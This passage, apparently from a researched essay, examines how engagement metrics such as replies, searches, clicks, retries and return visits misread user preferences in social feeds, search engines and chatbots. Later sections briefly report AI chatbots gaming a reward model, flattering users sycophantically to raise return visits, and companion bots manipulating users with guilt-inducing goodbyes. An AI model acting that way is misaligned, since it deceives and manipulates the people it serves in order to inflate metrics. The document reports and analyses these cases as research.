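Posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.302 with users' values, with no difference between the parties. People had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, but among those accounts' posts, the algorithm favoured the ones that suited them less. The correlation for favoured posts was −0.150 across all participants. In a second, preregistered study (its plan was fixed in advance), the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the algorithm may not really favour posts that conflict with Republicans' values.

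Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values. Replies followed this pattern less strongly in both parties, but only Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that conflicted with their values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own summary, is too broad in saying that users engage more with content they disagree with. That may be true of Democrats' replies, but it isn't true of likes or reposts.

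Epstein and colleagues propose that when a Democrat replies to a post on X to oppose it, the algorithm counts the reply as interest and shows them more posts of the same kind, creating a feedback loop. The evidence for this is limited because replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions. The researchers had value labels for 961 interactions from 149 people, so the reply figures are probably based on about 65 replies. They call for a larger, causal test of the mechanism.

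### What outsiders can't see

Other explanations fit the same correlations. The "For You" feed tended to favour posts about tradition, security and following rules, and hold back posts about caring. This general tilt could suit Republicans better than Democrats even if no individual feed had learned from angry replies. The likes, reposts and replies of X's users as a whole also matched Republicans' values better, and the algorithm may have learned from these.

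Outside researchers can compare the posts that go into a feed with those that come out, but they can't observe the predictions used to rank them. Nobody outside X could look up the algorithm's estimate of how likely a given Democrat was to reply to a given post, or remove the reply term and see what changed. The published code doesn't include the trained models. Narayanan explains in an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter kept them private because releasing them would violate users' privacy, and that without them nobody can work out why a particular post reached a particular person. Epstein and colleagues also had to interpret feeds from autumn 2024 using weights from 2023, which may have changed by then.

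In August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded to the study and confirmed the part of the mechanism that the study could only infer. Bier, who had access to the predictions, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the statement. According to Bier, X had fixed the problem the month before by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 when the post came from a friend, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier didn't publish the data behind this figure.

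Like Facebook's multipliers, the fix relies on the difference between friends and strangers, and it doesn't require X to work out whether a reply is hostile. A later change also doesn't take into account what the reply says. In December 2026 Mick described new labels in X's public code for posts that push people to reply, share or click. A post with the reply label is supposed to earn no points for predicted replies, although Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched on the last step. The label could apply to a post that begs for replies, but probably not to a sincere political post that people reply to because they are furious.

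TikTok creators have long suspected a similar loop, and say a video is "reaching the wrong audience" when it suddenly draws many hostile comments. Doyle (2024), in *Algorithms and the "Anti-Preference"*, analysed 1,455 posts and 454,540 comments, and found that videos that had gone quiet sometimes revived as much as ten months later, with new comments that were often distinctly positive or distinctly negative. Doyle theorises that TikTok counts a hostile comment as a successful recommendation and then finds other viewers who are likely to leave one. The pattern fits this theory, but hostile viewers could also arrive suddenly because a popular account criticised an old video, and the comments alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

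### What users say about the posts they get

Asking users about individual posts gives a stronger comparison. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked users what each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

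Each participant judged both feeds, so differences between people couldn't explain the results. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement-ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. For political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

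The tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They also felt angrier (by 0.27), but happier too (by 0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people less angry, because they assumed a platform that wants users to return would try to please them.

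Overall, participants wanted the tweets from the ranked feed slightly more than the others, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they wanted those from the ranked feed less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted in general, and on average a misleading one for political tweets. A check of overall satisfaction would have missed the loss on political tweets.

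These results concern the whole algorithm, which in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including watching a video and lingering on a tweet, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra anger came from replies. It also covered a single moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general. Long-term effects on opinion are less clear. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between the parties over as long as three months.

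### Do people who argue want to argue?

Defenders of engagement ranking can answer that people who argue are doing what they enjoy. Economists often trust what people choose (their revealed preference) over what they say in a survey (their stated preference), because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Twitter's own experiments seem to support this view, since users randomly given the engagement-ranked feed spent more time on the platform than those given the chronological one.

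People who enjoy arguing could have said in the survey that they wanted more tweets like the one that provoked them. Some may have done so, but on average people said they didn't want more of the political tweets. A wish to look civil probably doesn't explain this. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets each person said they wanted, it contained about as much hostility towards the person's political opponents as the engagement-ranked feed. People trying to impress the researchers would presumably have rejected the hostile tweets too.

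More time on a platform doesn't show that people want the posts they see, because someone can spend twenty minutes answering a post they wish they had never seen. They may well return the next day and still not want another post like it.

Facebook's staff raised a different objection when they debated the angry emoji. They argued that anger is a basic human emotion and can help people organise against corrupt or autocratic governments. Someone who presses "angry" under a report of a stolen election is probably angry at the people who stole it and may want everyone to see the report, so the reaction supports the post. Someone who presses it under a racist joke may be protesting against the joke. Both reactions look the same in a log that stores only "angry".

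This is a good argument against counting every angry reaction as a dislike, but a weaker one for counting each as five likes, which boosts the racist joke as much as the report. Setting the weight to zero avoids both mistakes but ignores people who meant their anger as a recommendation. Facebook could have tried to learn when anger was a recommendation by surveying viewers separately for each kind of post, as its researchers did with "haha" on civic posts. A positive weight for "angry" is a judgement about what anger means, although equal weights seemed to avoid making one. In January 2020, one researcher described the company's caution as being about "imposing judgement on different emotions' values".

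### Ranking by what people say they want

If engagement metrics count some negative reactions as interest, a platform could instead rank posts by users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scoring each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less partisan and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one.

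Much of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. These tweets accounted for almost all of the drop in partisan tweets, and the drop in hostility was a drop in hostility towards the reader's own side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. The engagement-ranked feed did better on this point, drawing 16% of its political tweets from the reader's opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed.

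This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile to opponents without showing people more of their own side. The ranking also had only twenty tweets to choose from, and engagement had already selected about half of them, so few may have been civil tweets from opponents. An earlier Facebook study that Milli and colleagues discuss found the opposite for race and religion. Engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it.

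Ranking by values carries the same risk. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built feeds around values that users chose, and found that these differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Ziv Epstein, first author on the X study, told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matches a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". Epstein also guessed that many people value meeting different views. A platform could check this by asking them.

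A platform can use its few survey answers to learn what the far more plentiful clicks and replies mean. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings, and that this can make people more likely to keep using the service.

Showing people fewer hostile posts may still lower engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in which people whose feeds had fewer hostile political posts spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. People who saw more of those posts reported more anger and sadness. A company that judges its feed by time and likes would rate the less hostile feed as worse.

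## Bad results that produce more activity

A system's failures can raise its score even if nobody gets angry. When a search engine gives poor results, people have to search again, so a company that counts searches records an increase. The same can happen with clicks on disappointing articles and with messages to a chatbot that keeps getting the answer wrong.

### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes such a case at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's engineers evaluated changes with A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions and compare what they do. In one test, a bug gave a group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

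Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the bug seemed to help with both. People who couldn't find what they wanted in the main results tried other queries and clicked on more advertisements, because the advertisements were now more relevant than the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if the two measures had been a good guide, Microsoft should have made its results worse on purpose. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more for a while, until its customers go elsewhere.

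None of these users had to complain or even notice that something was wrong. Bing's count left out consecutive identical queries within half an hour, so the increase can't have come from people resubmitting the same query.

### Why Bing chose sessions per user

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of distinct queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

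A session starts with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. Experimenters can't judge an A/B test by the number of users, because they decide how many people see each version.

Queries per session should usually be low, since people want to finish their task quickly. But the number can also fall because users gave up, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing it only if users still complete their tasks. Sessions per user should be high, because satisfied users come back more often. Bing made this metric a key part of how it evaluated experiments. It would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and another began.

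Suppose a search engine's average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. A bug raises the number of queries per session to 2.3, and some users start going elsewhere, so sessions per user fall to 9.6. Queries per user rise to about 22, a gain of 10%, even though people are using the search engine less often. Queries per user and sessions per user would lead to opposite decisions about this change.

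Sessions per user can also be misleading. A person who gives up on a search at noon and tries again at one o'clock starts a new session, which counts in the search engine's favour. More seriously, people change their habits slowly, so a short experiment may not detect the damage done by bad results.

In 2015, Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues at Yandex, a Russian search engine, ran eight A/B tests of substantial changes for *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction*. Experts considered five of the changes improvements and three degradations. Sessions per user never contradicted the experts, but it detected only two of the changes, both improvements. It missed all three degradations, including a return to a year-old ranking algorithm.

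The time until a user's first click did worse, with one correct result and two wrong ones. The most sensitive measure was a prediction of whether the user would switch to a rival search engine. Arkhipova and colleagues trained a model on 224,000 sessions from people whose browser or toolbar recorded such switches, and applied it to all users. It detected five of the eight changes and got none wrong. Another version, which also used clicks on advertisements and on special results such as images, wrongly classified an improvement as a degradation. The test had changed which of these results users could click on, so the clicks no longer meant what they did in the training data.

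Companies still count more searches as a gain. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion...*, a 2025 paper on a system that suggests queries as people type, reports a 15-day A/B test in which the number of searches rose by 4.4%. The paper presents the increase as a sign that the system made people more interested in searching. That is plausible because the share of users who came back to the feature the next day also rose, by 0.65%. Without that second figure, the increase in searches could equally mean that the suggestions were poor and people had to search again.

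### Clicks that come before the judgement

People decide whether to click on an article from its headline, so the log records the click before they know whether the article is any good. A reader who abandons a disappointing article after five seconds may open three others in the time it would have taken to read a good one. Disappointing articles can therefore increase clicks per visit.

In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) use "false positive" to mean a recorded interaction with something the user turned out to dislike. In data from Adressa, a Norwegian news site, they counted a click as a false positive if the reader left within 10 seconds. This applied to 247,628 of 419,491 clicks, or 59%. For books on Amazon and for restaurants and bars on Yelp, they counted interactions rated below 3 out of 5 as false positives, which made up about 7% and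 16% of the interactions, respectively.

The 10-second rule is crude. A reader who wants a football score may be satisfied after five seconds, and another may spend ten minutes on an article that annoys them. Even so, removing the suspected false positives improved the recommendations. Wang and colleagues trained the same recommender with and without them and measured what share of the items users had really liked appeared in its top 20 recommendations. On Adressa, the share was 40% without the false positives and 31% with them. On the Amazon data, it was much lower in both cases, and the false positives reduced it by about a tenth.

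### Dropping suspicious clicks

Many companies don't know how long people read or whether they liked what they bought. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to identify false positives from the clicks alone. Their method uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's prediction fits an example. For a recorded click, the loss is

loss = −log(p)

where p is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the user would interact with the item. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1, it is about 2.3.

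Early in training, false positives tended to have larger losses than genuine interactions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because items people dislike resemble the ones they never chose. By the end of training, the model had memorised both and the difference in loss had almost disappeared, so the method has to act while the model is still learning.

One version, the truncated loss, ignores recorded interactions whose loss is above a threshold. The share it ignores after T training steps is

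share dropped = min(αT, ε)

where α sets how fast the share grows and ε is its maximum. At the start the model learns from everything, because it can't yet tell good interactions from bad ones. The other version, the reweighted loss, keeps every interaction but multiplies its loss by p to the power β. With β at 0.2, an interaction that the model considered 90% likely keeps about 98% of its weight, and one that it considered 10% likely keeps about 63%.

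Wang and colleagues tested both versions on three recommenders, and average performance across the three datasets improved by 2.5% to 14.4%. Their method assumes that false positives are a minority, which wasn't true of the news clicks. The truncated loss improved two of the recommenders by only about 3% and 1% on those clicks, though it improved the third by much more.

The method also discards a lot of good data. On the Amazon books data, it found nearly half of the false positives, but they made up only about 10% of the interactions it discarded. That is twice the share expected from discarding at random, and the recommendations still improved. Performance fell sharply when the method was allowed to discard more than 40% of interactions.

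A large loss means only that the model gave the interaction a low probability. Suppose someone who reads nothing but football news opens an opera review and loves it. The click is unusual for this reader, so the truncated loss may discard it, and the reader is then less likely to see another opera review. A click on a misleading football headline is easy to predict, so it stays in the data even though it was a mistake.

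Wang and colleagues found that the method also improved recommendations for people with few recorded interactions. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the method harmed people with unusual tastes, because how often people use a service doesn't determine how unusual their tastes are.

Later methods have the same problem. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (2025) proposes accounting for differences in users' reliability. Some users, for instance, are "wandering" and click without much interest. Users with more false positives had larger average losses, but a person with consistently unusual tastes could have them too. *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (2026) describes a method that also uses the loss to correct labels. If it changed the label of the click on the opera review, it would turn a sign of enjoyment into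 a sign of dislike, creating a new polarity error.

### Training a chatbot to get a reply

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of activity as measures of a chatbot's quality. It used conversations between the public and BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta, from August 2022 to January 2023. The chatbot and its users each wrote 3.1 million of the messages. BlenderBot was small and weak compared with today's chatbots, but the experiment is still useful because it compared several signals on the same data.

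Each signal labelled a BlenderBot message as good or bad according to what the user did next. The simplest counted the message as good if the user replied at all. Others required a reply of at least 5 or 20 words. The rest required a reply of at least 5 words that also expressed a particular emotion, such as joy. Pang and colleagues knew that a long reply could be a tirade against the chatbot, and called these signals coarse proxies.

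Each signal had its own classifier, a program trained to read the conversation so far and predict whether a possible next message would earn the "good" label. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the classifier selected the one with the highest score. BlenderBot itself didn't change, so any difference came from which of its replies the classifier selected.

Paid crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The preference column in the table shows the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5, a language model, judged the other properties, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

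| How the reply was chosen | Preference (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable of the 20 | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
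| Not negative, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing messages that were likely to get a reply made BlenderBot more controversial and less friendly. Crowdworkers didn't like the results any better, even though the classifier's average score rose from 0.957 to 0.999. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen messages may provoke people into answering. They didn't put the new versions online, so the experiment doesn't show that real users would have replied more often.

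Each percentage comes from 200 messages. Unfriendly messages rose from 9% to 12.5%, a difference of seven messages, which could easily be chance. Controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, a difference of 15, which is more convincing. The fall to 8.5% with the joy signal is the best supported of the three changes.

Length was a partly accurate proxy. Replies chosen because they were likely to draw 20 words or more from the user won 43% of their comparisons and lost 31%, the largest margin of any signal. People probably write more when a conversation interests them. But this signal also produced as many unfriendly messages as the "user replied" signal, and when Pang and colleagues excluded unfriendly, controversial, insincere and off-topic messages, the margin grew from 12 points to about 16. A developer could therefore use length and filter out the bad messages separately.

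The joy signal has a drawback too. A user who is talking about a death in the family won't reply joyfully to a kind message, so the message would be scored as a failure. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could also keep people from discussing serious subjects such as injustice.

They had also hoped to use the length of the whole conversation, but they dropped this signal because the classifier predicted the number of later messages with only 59% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. How long people talk may depend mostly on things other than any one message, such as how much time they have.

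### Continuing the conversation on Instagram and WhatsApp

Meta later used a similar signal in a product with millions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of a language model for AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal was whether the user continued the conversation within 10 minutes of a message, which the researchers took as a sign that the content was engaging and satisfactory.

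The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. Nie and colleagues used predictions of whether a user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up only as an extra score when picking good answers as training examples. They decided against training the model directly on these predictions because it could learn to exploit their biases. For example, people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when polite phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so a model could raise its score by adding more of them. The predictions also depended too much on how satisfied the user had been before the latest message.

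Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how often people used the characters at all, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how active those users were. The twelfth version's failure was a case of reward hacking. One reward model rated its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but activity among its users fell by 2.9%.

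The A/B tests measured success by engagement, so they can't show whether people continued because they were satisfied. Some of Meta's other measures improved. The share of conversations in which the model broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth, and unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Engagement and these aspects of quality can evidently rise together, at least when developers track both. Fewer refusals may have been one reason people continued.

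### Retries counted as demand

For a chatbot that helps people with tasks, extra messages are more likely to be a bad sign. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, modelled what happens when a company saves computing power by sending requests to a weaker model. If an answer fails with probability d, and a user whose answer failed asks again with probability ρ, the average number of attempts per task is

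M = 1 / (1 − dρ)

In Sanabria's example, the weaker model fails 60% of the time and 80% of the dissatisfied users ask again, so M, the average number of attempts per task, is 1/(1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or about 1.92. The stronger model never fails, so each task takes one attempt.

Suppose 1,000 people each bring one task. The stronger model receives 1,000 requests and satisfies everyone. The weaker model receives about 1,920 requests and satisfies about 770 people, while the other 230 give up. A company that counted requests would conclude that the weaker model was almost twice as popular. The weaker model also uses 15% more of the company's capacity, because it takes about 115 milliseconds per task and the stronger one takes 100. A company that measured only the time per request would miss this, because each request to the weaker model takes just 60 milliseconds.

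The failure rates are invented, and every attempt in the model has the same chance of failing. A real user may explain the task better the second time, or ask for something the chatbot will never get right. But the example shows a problem with ordinary logs, which don't distinguish retries from new requests. Sanabria corrects for this by multiplying the logged number of requests by 1 − dρ, which requires an estimate of how often attempts fail and users ask again.

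Even someone who reads the messages can find it hard to recognise a retry. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives two examples of what it calls re-attempts without feedback. In one, a user asks for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, then asks for the "Best" prompts. In the other, a user asks for 20 more creative themes for a summer camp, then asks for "20 more". The second wallpaper request probably signalled dissatisfaction. The second camp request may have too, but the user could also have liked the list and wanted a longer one. If so, a rule that counted every repeated request as a failure would make the opposite error, recording a good result as a bad one.

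### Are longer conversations better?

Studies that compare conversation length with people's judgements suggest that length is a poor measure of chatbot quality. In *SENSE-7* (2025), participants rated the empathy of a chatbot's messages in 695 conversations. Conversations with at least one "poor" rating had an average of 11.7 turns, compared with 9.5 for the others, and users wrote 190 characters per turn in them, compared with 141.

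The differences in turns and in characters per turn were both small, and the difference in turns may be partly due to longer conversations having more chances to include a poor message. If every message had a 3% chance of a poor rating, 26% of conversations with 10 turns would contain one, and 46% of those with 20 turns. The extra characters per turn are harder to explain this way, and fit the idea that people write more when they have something to correct or clarify.

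*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, found almost no relationship between a conversation's length and the quality of the model. But its participants had to annotate every turn, and only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six turns, so the result may not hold for longer ones. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) also points out that a total for the whole conversation doesn't identify which message satisfied or disappointed the user.

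*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studied companion chatbots that respond to a goodbye with messages such as "I exist solely for you". It tested whether people stayed out of curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment. An angry user might leave, but might also send more messages to complain or correct the chatbot. If success is measured by the number of messages, staying for any of these four reasons counts as success.

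Delays make people less likely to continue a conversation, whatever the answer contains. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Answers of the same length from the same model took longer to arrive when the company running the model had congested servers. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of a little over 20%. The slower answers were no less likely to win the vote.

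Chen and colleagues found the same effect in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies. A wrong answer can therefore increase the number of messages, while a slow one reduces it. If a chatbot became both slower and less accurate, the two effects could cancel out and leave its message count unchanged.

Longer sessions can be a good sign on services where people browse for pleasure. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people whose sessions lasted longer than five minutes typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner than people with shorter ones. This doesn't show that the long sessions caused the earlier return, since keen users may do both. Among the signals within a session, saving items and exploring them in depth best predicted continued use. Large amounts of shallow browsing were often a misleading signal once the researchers adjusted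 for how much each person had been shown.

### Return visits to chatbots

OpenAI measures something close to Bing's sessions per user. It wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* in August 2025 that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

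Return visits avoid the problem of retries within a conversation, but they don't show why people return. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with HH because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and flattered people excessively. The problem was sycophancy, not a polarity error. Satisfied users may well have returned to HH more often, as Kohavi and colleagues assume, so counting return visits favoured the flattery.

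For this reason, some developers combine return visits with other measures. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a well-being chatbot whose training weighted both signs of therapeutic progress and the user's relationship with the chatbot, so that user retention was not rewarded on its own. The developers also tracked distress and complaints during the A/B test and would have stopped it if either had risen.

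## Negative feedback that is missing, ignored or weakly counted

People who dislike something often do nothing that a system records, and when they do object, the system may give the objection little weight or discard it. For example, a log of television viewing time has the same entry for a programme somebody hated but watched to the end as for their favourite. If they avoid a programme, the log has no entry, just as if they had never heard of it. A purchase log also doesn't distinguish products people avoid from products they don't know about.

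### Logs that record only what people did

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes an influential way to learn from such logs. Its data came from about 300,000 television set-top boxes and covered roughly 17,000 programmes over four weeks. Hu and colleagues couldn't ask viewers for ratings, and they listed the lack of negative feedback as the first peculiarity of this kind of data.

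Developers who train a recommender on ratings can leave out the films a person hasn't rated, because the ratings already include bad ones. With viewing records, leaving out the programmes a person hasn't watched would remove most of the signs of dislike. Hu and colleagues therefore trained on every pairing of a viewer and a programme, including the empty ones, and gave each pairing two numbers. The preference p is 1 if the person watched any of the programme and 0 if they didn't. The confidence c is the weight that this 1 or 0 receives in training:

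c = 1 + αr

Here r is the number of full viewings, so 0.7 means 70% of one showing, and α is a constant that worked well at 40. Training looks for predictions p̂ that make the sum of c(p − p̂)² over all the pairings as small as possible, with an extra penalty to keep the model from memorising the data. Some invented viewers show what the two numbers can and can't express:

| What the viewer did | r | Preference | Confidence |
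|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never heard of the programme | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoided it on purpose | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switched off in disgust after a tenth | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Watched it once and hated it | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Watched it once and loved it | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Watched four episodes to mock them | 4 | 1 | 161 |

A programme that the viewer watched but hated is recorded as a positive with high confidence. Correctly predicting 0 for it would add 41 to the training loss, while wrongly predicting 1 for a programme the viewer had avoided would add only 1. Further viewing doesn't correct the error, because it raises the confidence and leaves the preference at 1.

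Hu and colleagues noted that a view could mislead because the viewer might be asleep. They therefore gave less weight to later programmes on the same channel, so that the third counted half as much and the fifth almost nothing. This lowers the model's confidence that the person liked a programme, but never counts the view as a dislike.

Another of their adjustments gives early switch-offs more weight as positive feedback. Some boxes had recorded the same programme hundreds of times, so for the television data Hu and colleagues used the logarithm of r divided by 0.00000001. Under that formula, a viewer who gives up after a tenth of a programme adds seven eighths as much confidence as one who watches all of it. A developer could require a minimum viewing time before setting the preference to 1, as Hu and colleagues suggest, but programmes that people finish and hate would still be recorded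 as preferred.

To test the method, the researchers had the model rank all the programmes for each viewer, then checked where the programmes that person watched the following week fell in the list. On average, they were 8.35% of the way down, compared with 16.46% for a list sorted by popularity and 50% for a random one. Separating preference from confidence improved the ranking. With models of the same size, the average position was 13.40% when the model learned directly from viewing counts, 10.49% when it learned from preferences alone and 8.56% when it used both preference and confidence.

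Watching a programme is probably a good enough sign, in most cases, that the person liked it. But the test counted a recommendation as good if the person watched at least half of the programme, so a model that kept suggesting programmes people watched in irritation would also have scored well.

### What silence means

Missing feedback can still be evidence if a developer knows when people tend to stay silent. Robert Loftin and colleagues studied people who trained virtual agents by reward and punishment. Some trainers are more likely to reward a good action than to punish a bad one, and for others the reverse is true, so silence means different things from different trainers. Programs that accounted for each trainer's strategy could learn from silence, and needed less feedback than programs that treated feedback as a number to maximise.

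Suppose an agent is equally likely to act correctly or wrongly. One trainer rewards 80% of correct actions and punishes 10% of wrong ones, and so stays silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. When this trainer is silent, the chance that the action was correct falls from 50% to 18%. A second trainer rewards 10% of correct actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones, and so stays silent after 90% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones. This trainer's silence raises the chance to 82%. A program that treats silence as approval would learn badly from the first trainer, though it would learn well from the second.

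For a chatbot, the meaning of silence depends partly on the design of the feedback buttons. In the earlier example, 5% of 800 satisfied users press thumbs-up and 30% of 200 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Of the 900 people who press nothing, 84% are satisfied, compared with 80% of all users, so silence is weak evidence of a good answer. If the company hides the thumbs-down button in a menu and only 2% of dissatisfied users find it, the share falls to just under 80%, and silence provides almost no information about the answer.

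### Rejecting videos on YouTube

A dislike button records negative feedback, but it helps users only if the system acts on it. *Meager and inadequate* reports a randomised experiment in which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tested YouTube's feedback buttons. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a different one of its own signals for each group: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In a control group, it sent nothing. People in the control group could still respond to an unwanted video by watching other things, so comparing the groups isolates the effect of the signal.

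Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. Research assistants judged about 40,000 of these pairs, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgements to assess the rest. Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video, as it was in about 2.3% of the control group's pairs.

All four signals reduced the rate of bad recommendations, but even the most effective prevented fewer than half of them. "Don't recommend channel" and "remove from watch history" worked better than "dislike" and "not interested", which made very little difference. Mozilla based these comparisons on pairs its assistants had checked. Those pairs weren't a random sample, so the differences between the groups are more reliable than the rates themselves.

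Similar videos aren't always unwanted, since a person who rejects one list of scary film scenes may be happy to see another. "Don't recommend channel" gives a clearer test because its label is a specific instruction. After people in the control group rejected a video, about 0.4% of their later recommendations came from the same channel, compared with about 0.1% for people whose button sent the instruction. YouTube therefore seems to have followed the instruction most of the time. Some of the remaining cases may have come from people who later watched the channel, though Mozilla doubts this explains all of them.

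Mozilla's experiment measured only what YouTube recommended, so it doesn't establish Mozilla's conclusion that YouTube isn't very interested in what its users want. YouTube might give the signals a low weight, or a high weight that people's viewing outweighs. The signals worked slightly better on the home page than in the sidebar beside a video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube relies less on feedback in the sidebar because it already knows what the person is watching.

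Button design also affects how much negative feedback YouTube receives. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. People who had Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people who didn't. This difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people gave far more feedback than others. Among people who gave feedback at most 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was significant. Leaving out the heaviest users may have distorted the comparison, since the button could push people over the limit, but the ratio between the two groups' rates was about the same with or without those users.

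### "Not Interested" on TikTok

TikTok users have long complained that the "Not Interested" button doesn't work. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University tested it with automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They trained an account to like a topic, then copied its history to new accounts by replaying the messages the app had sent to TikTok. The copies could then behave differently from the same starting point, which isn't possible with real people.

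In the first experiment, the topic was cooking. Each account went through 200 videos, with two accounts for each kind of behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped every video, and 4.75% for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested". The last figure wasn't significantly different from cooking's share of the feed for accounts that had never shown an interest in it.

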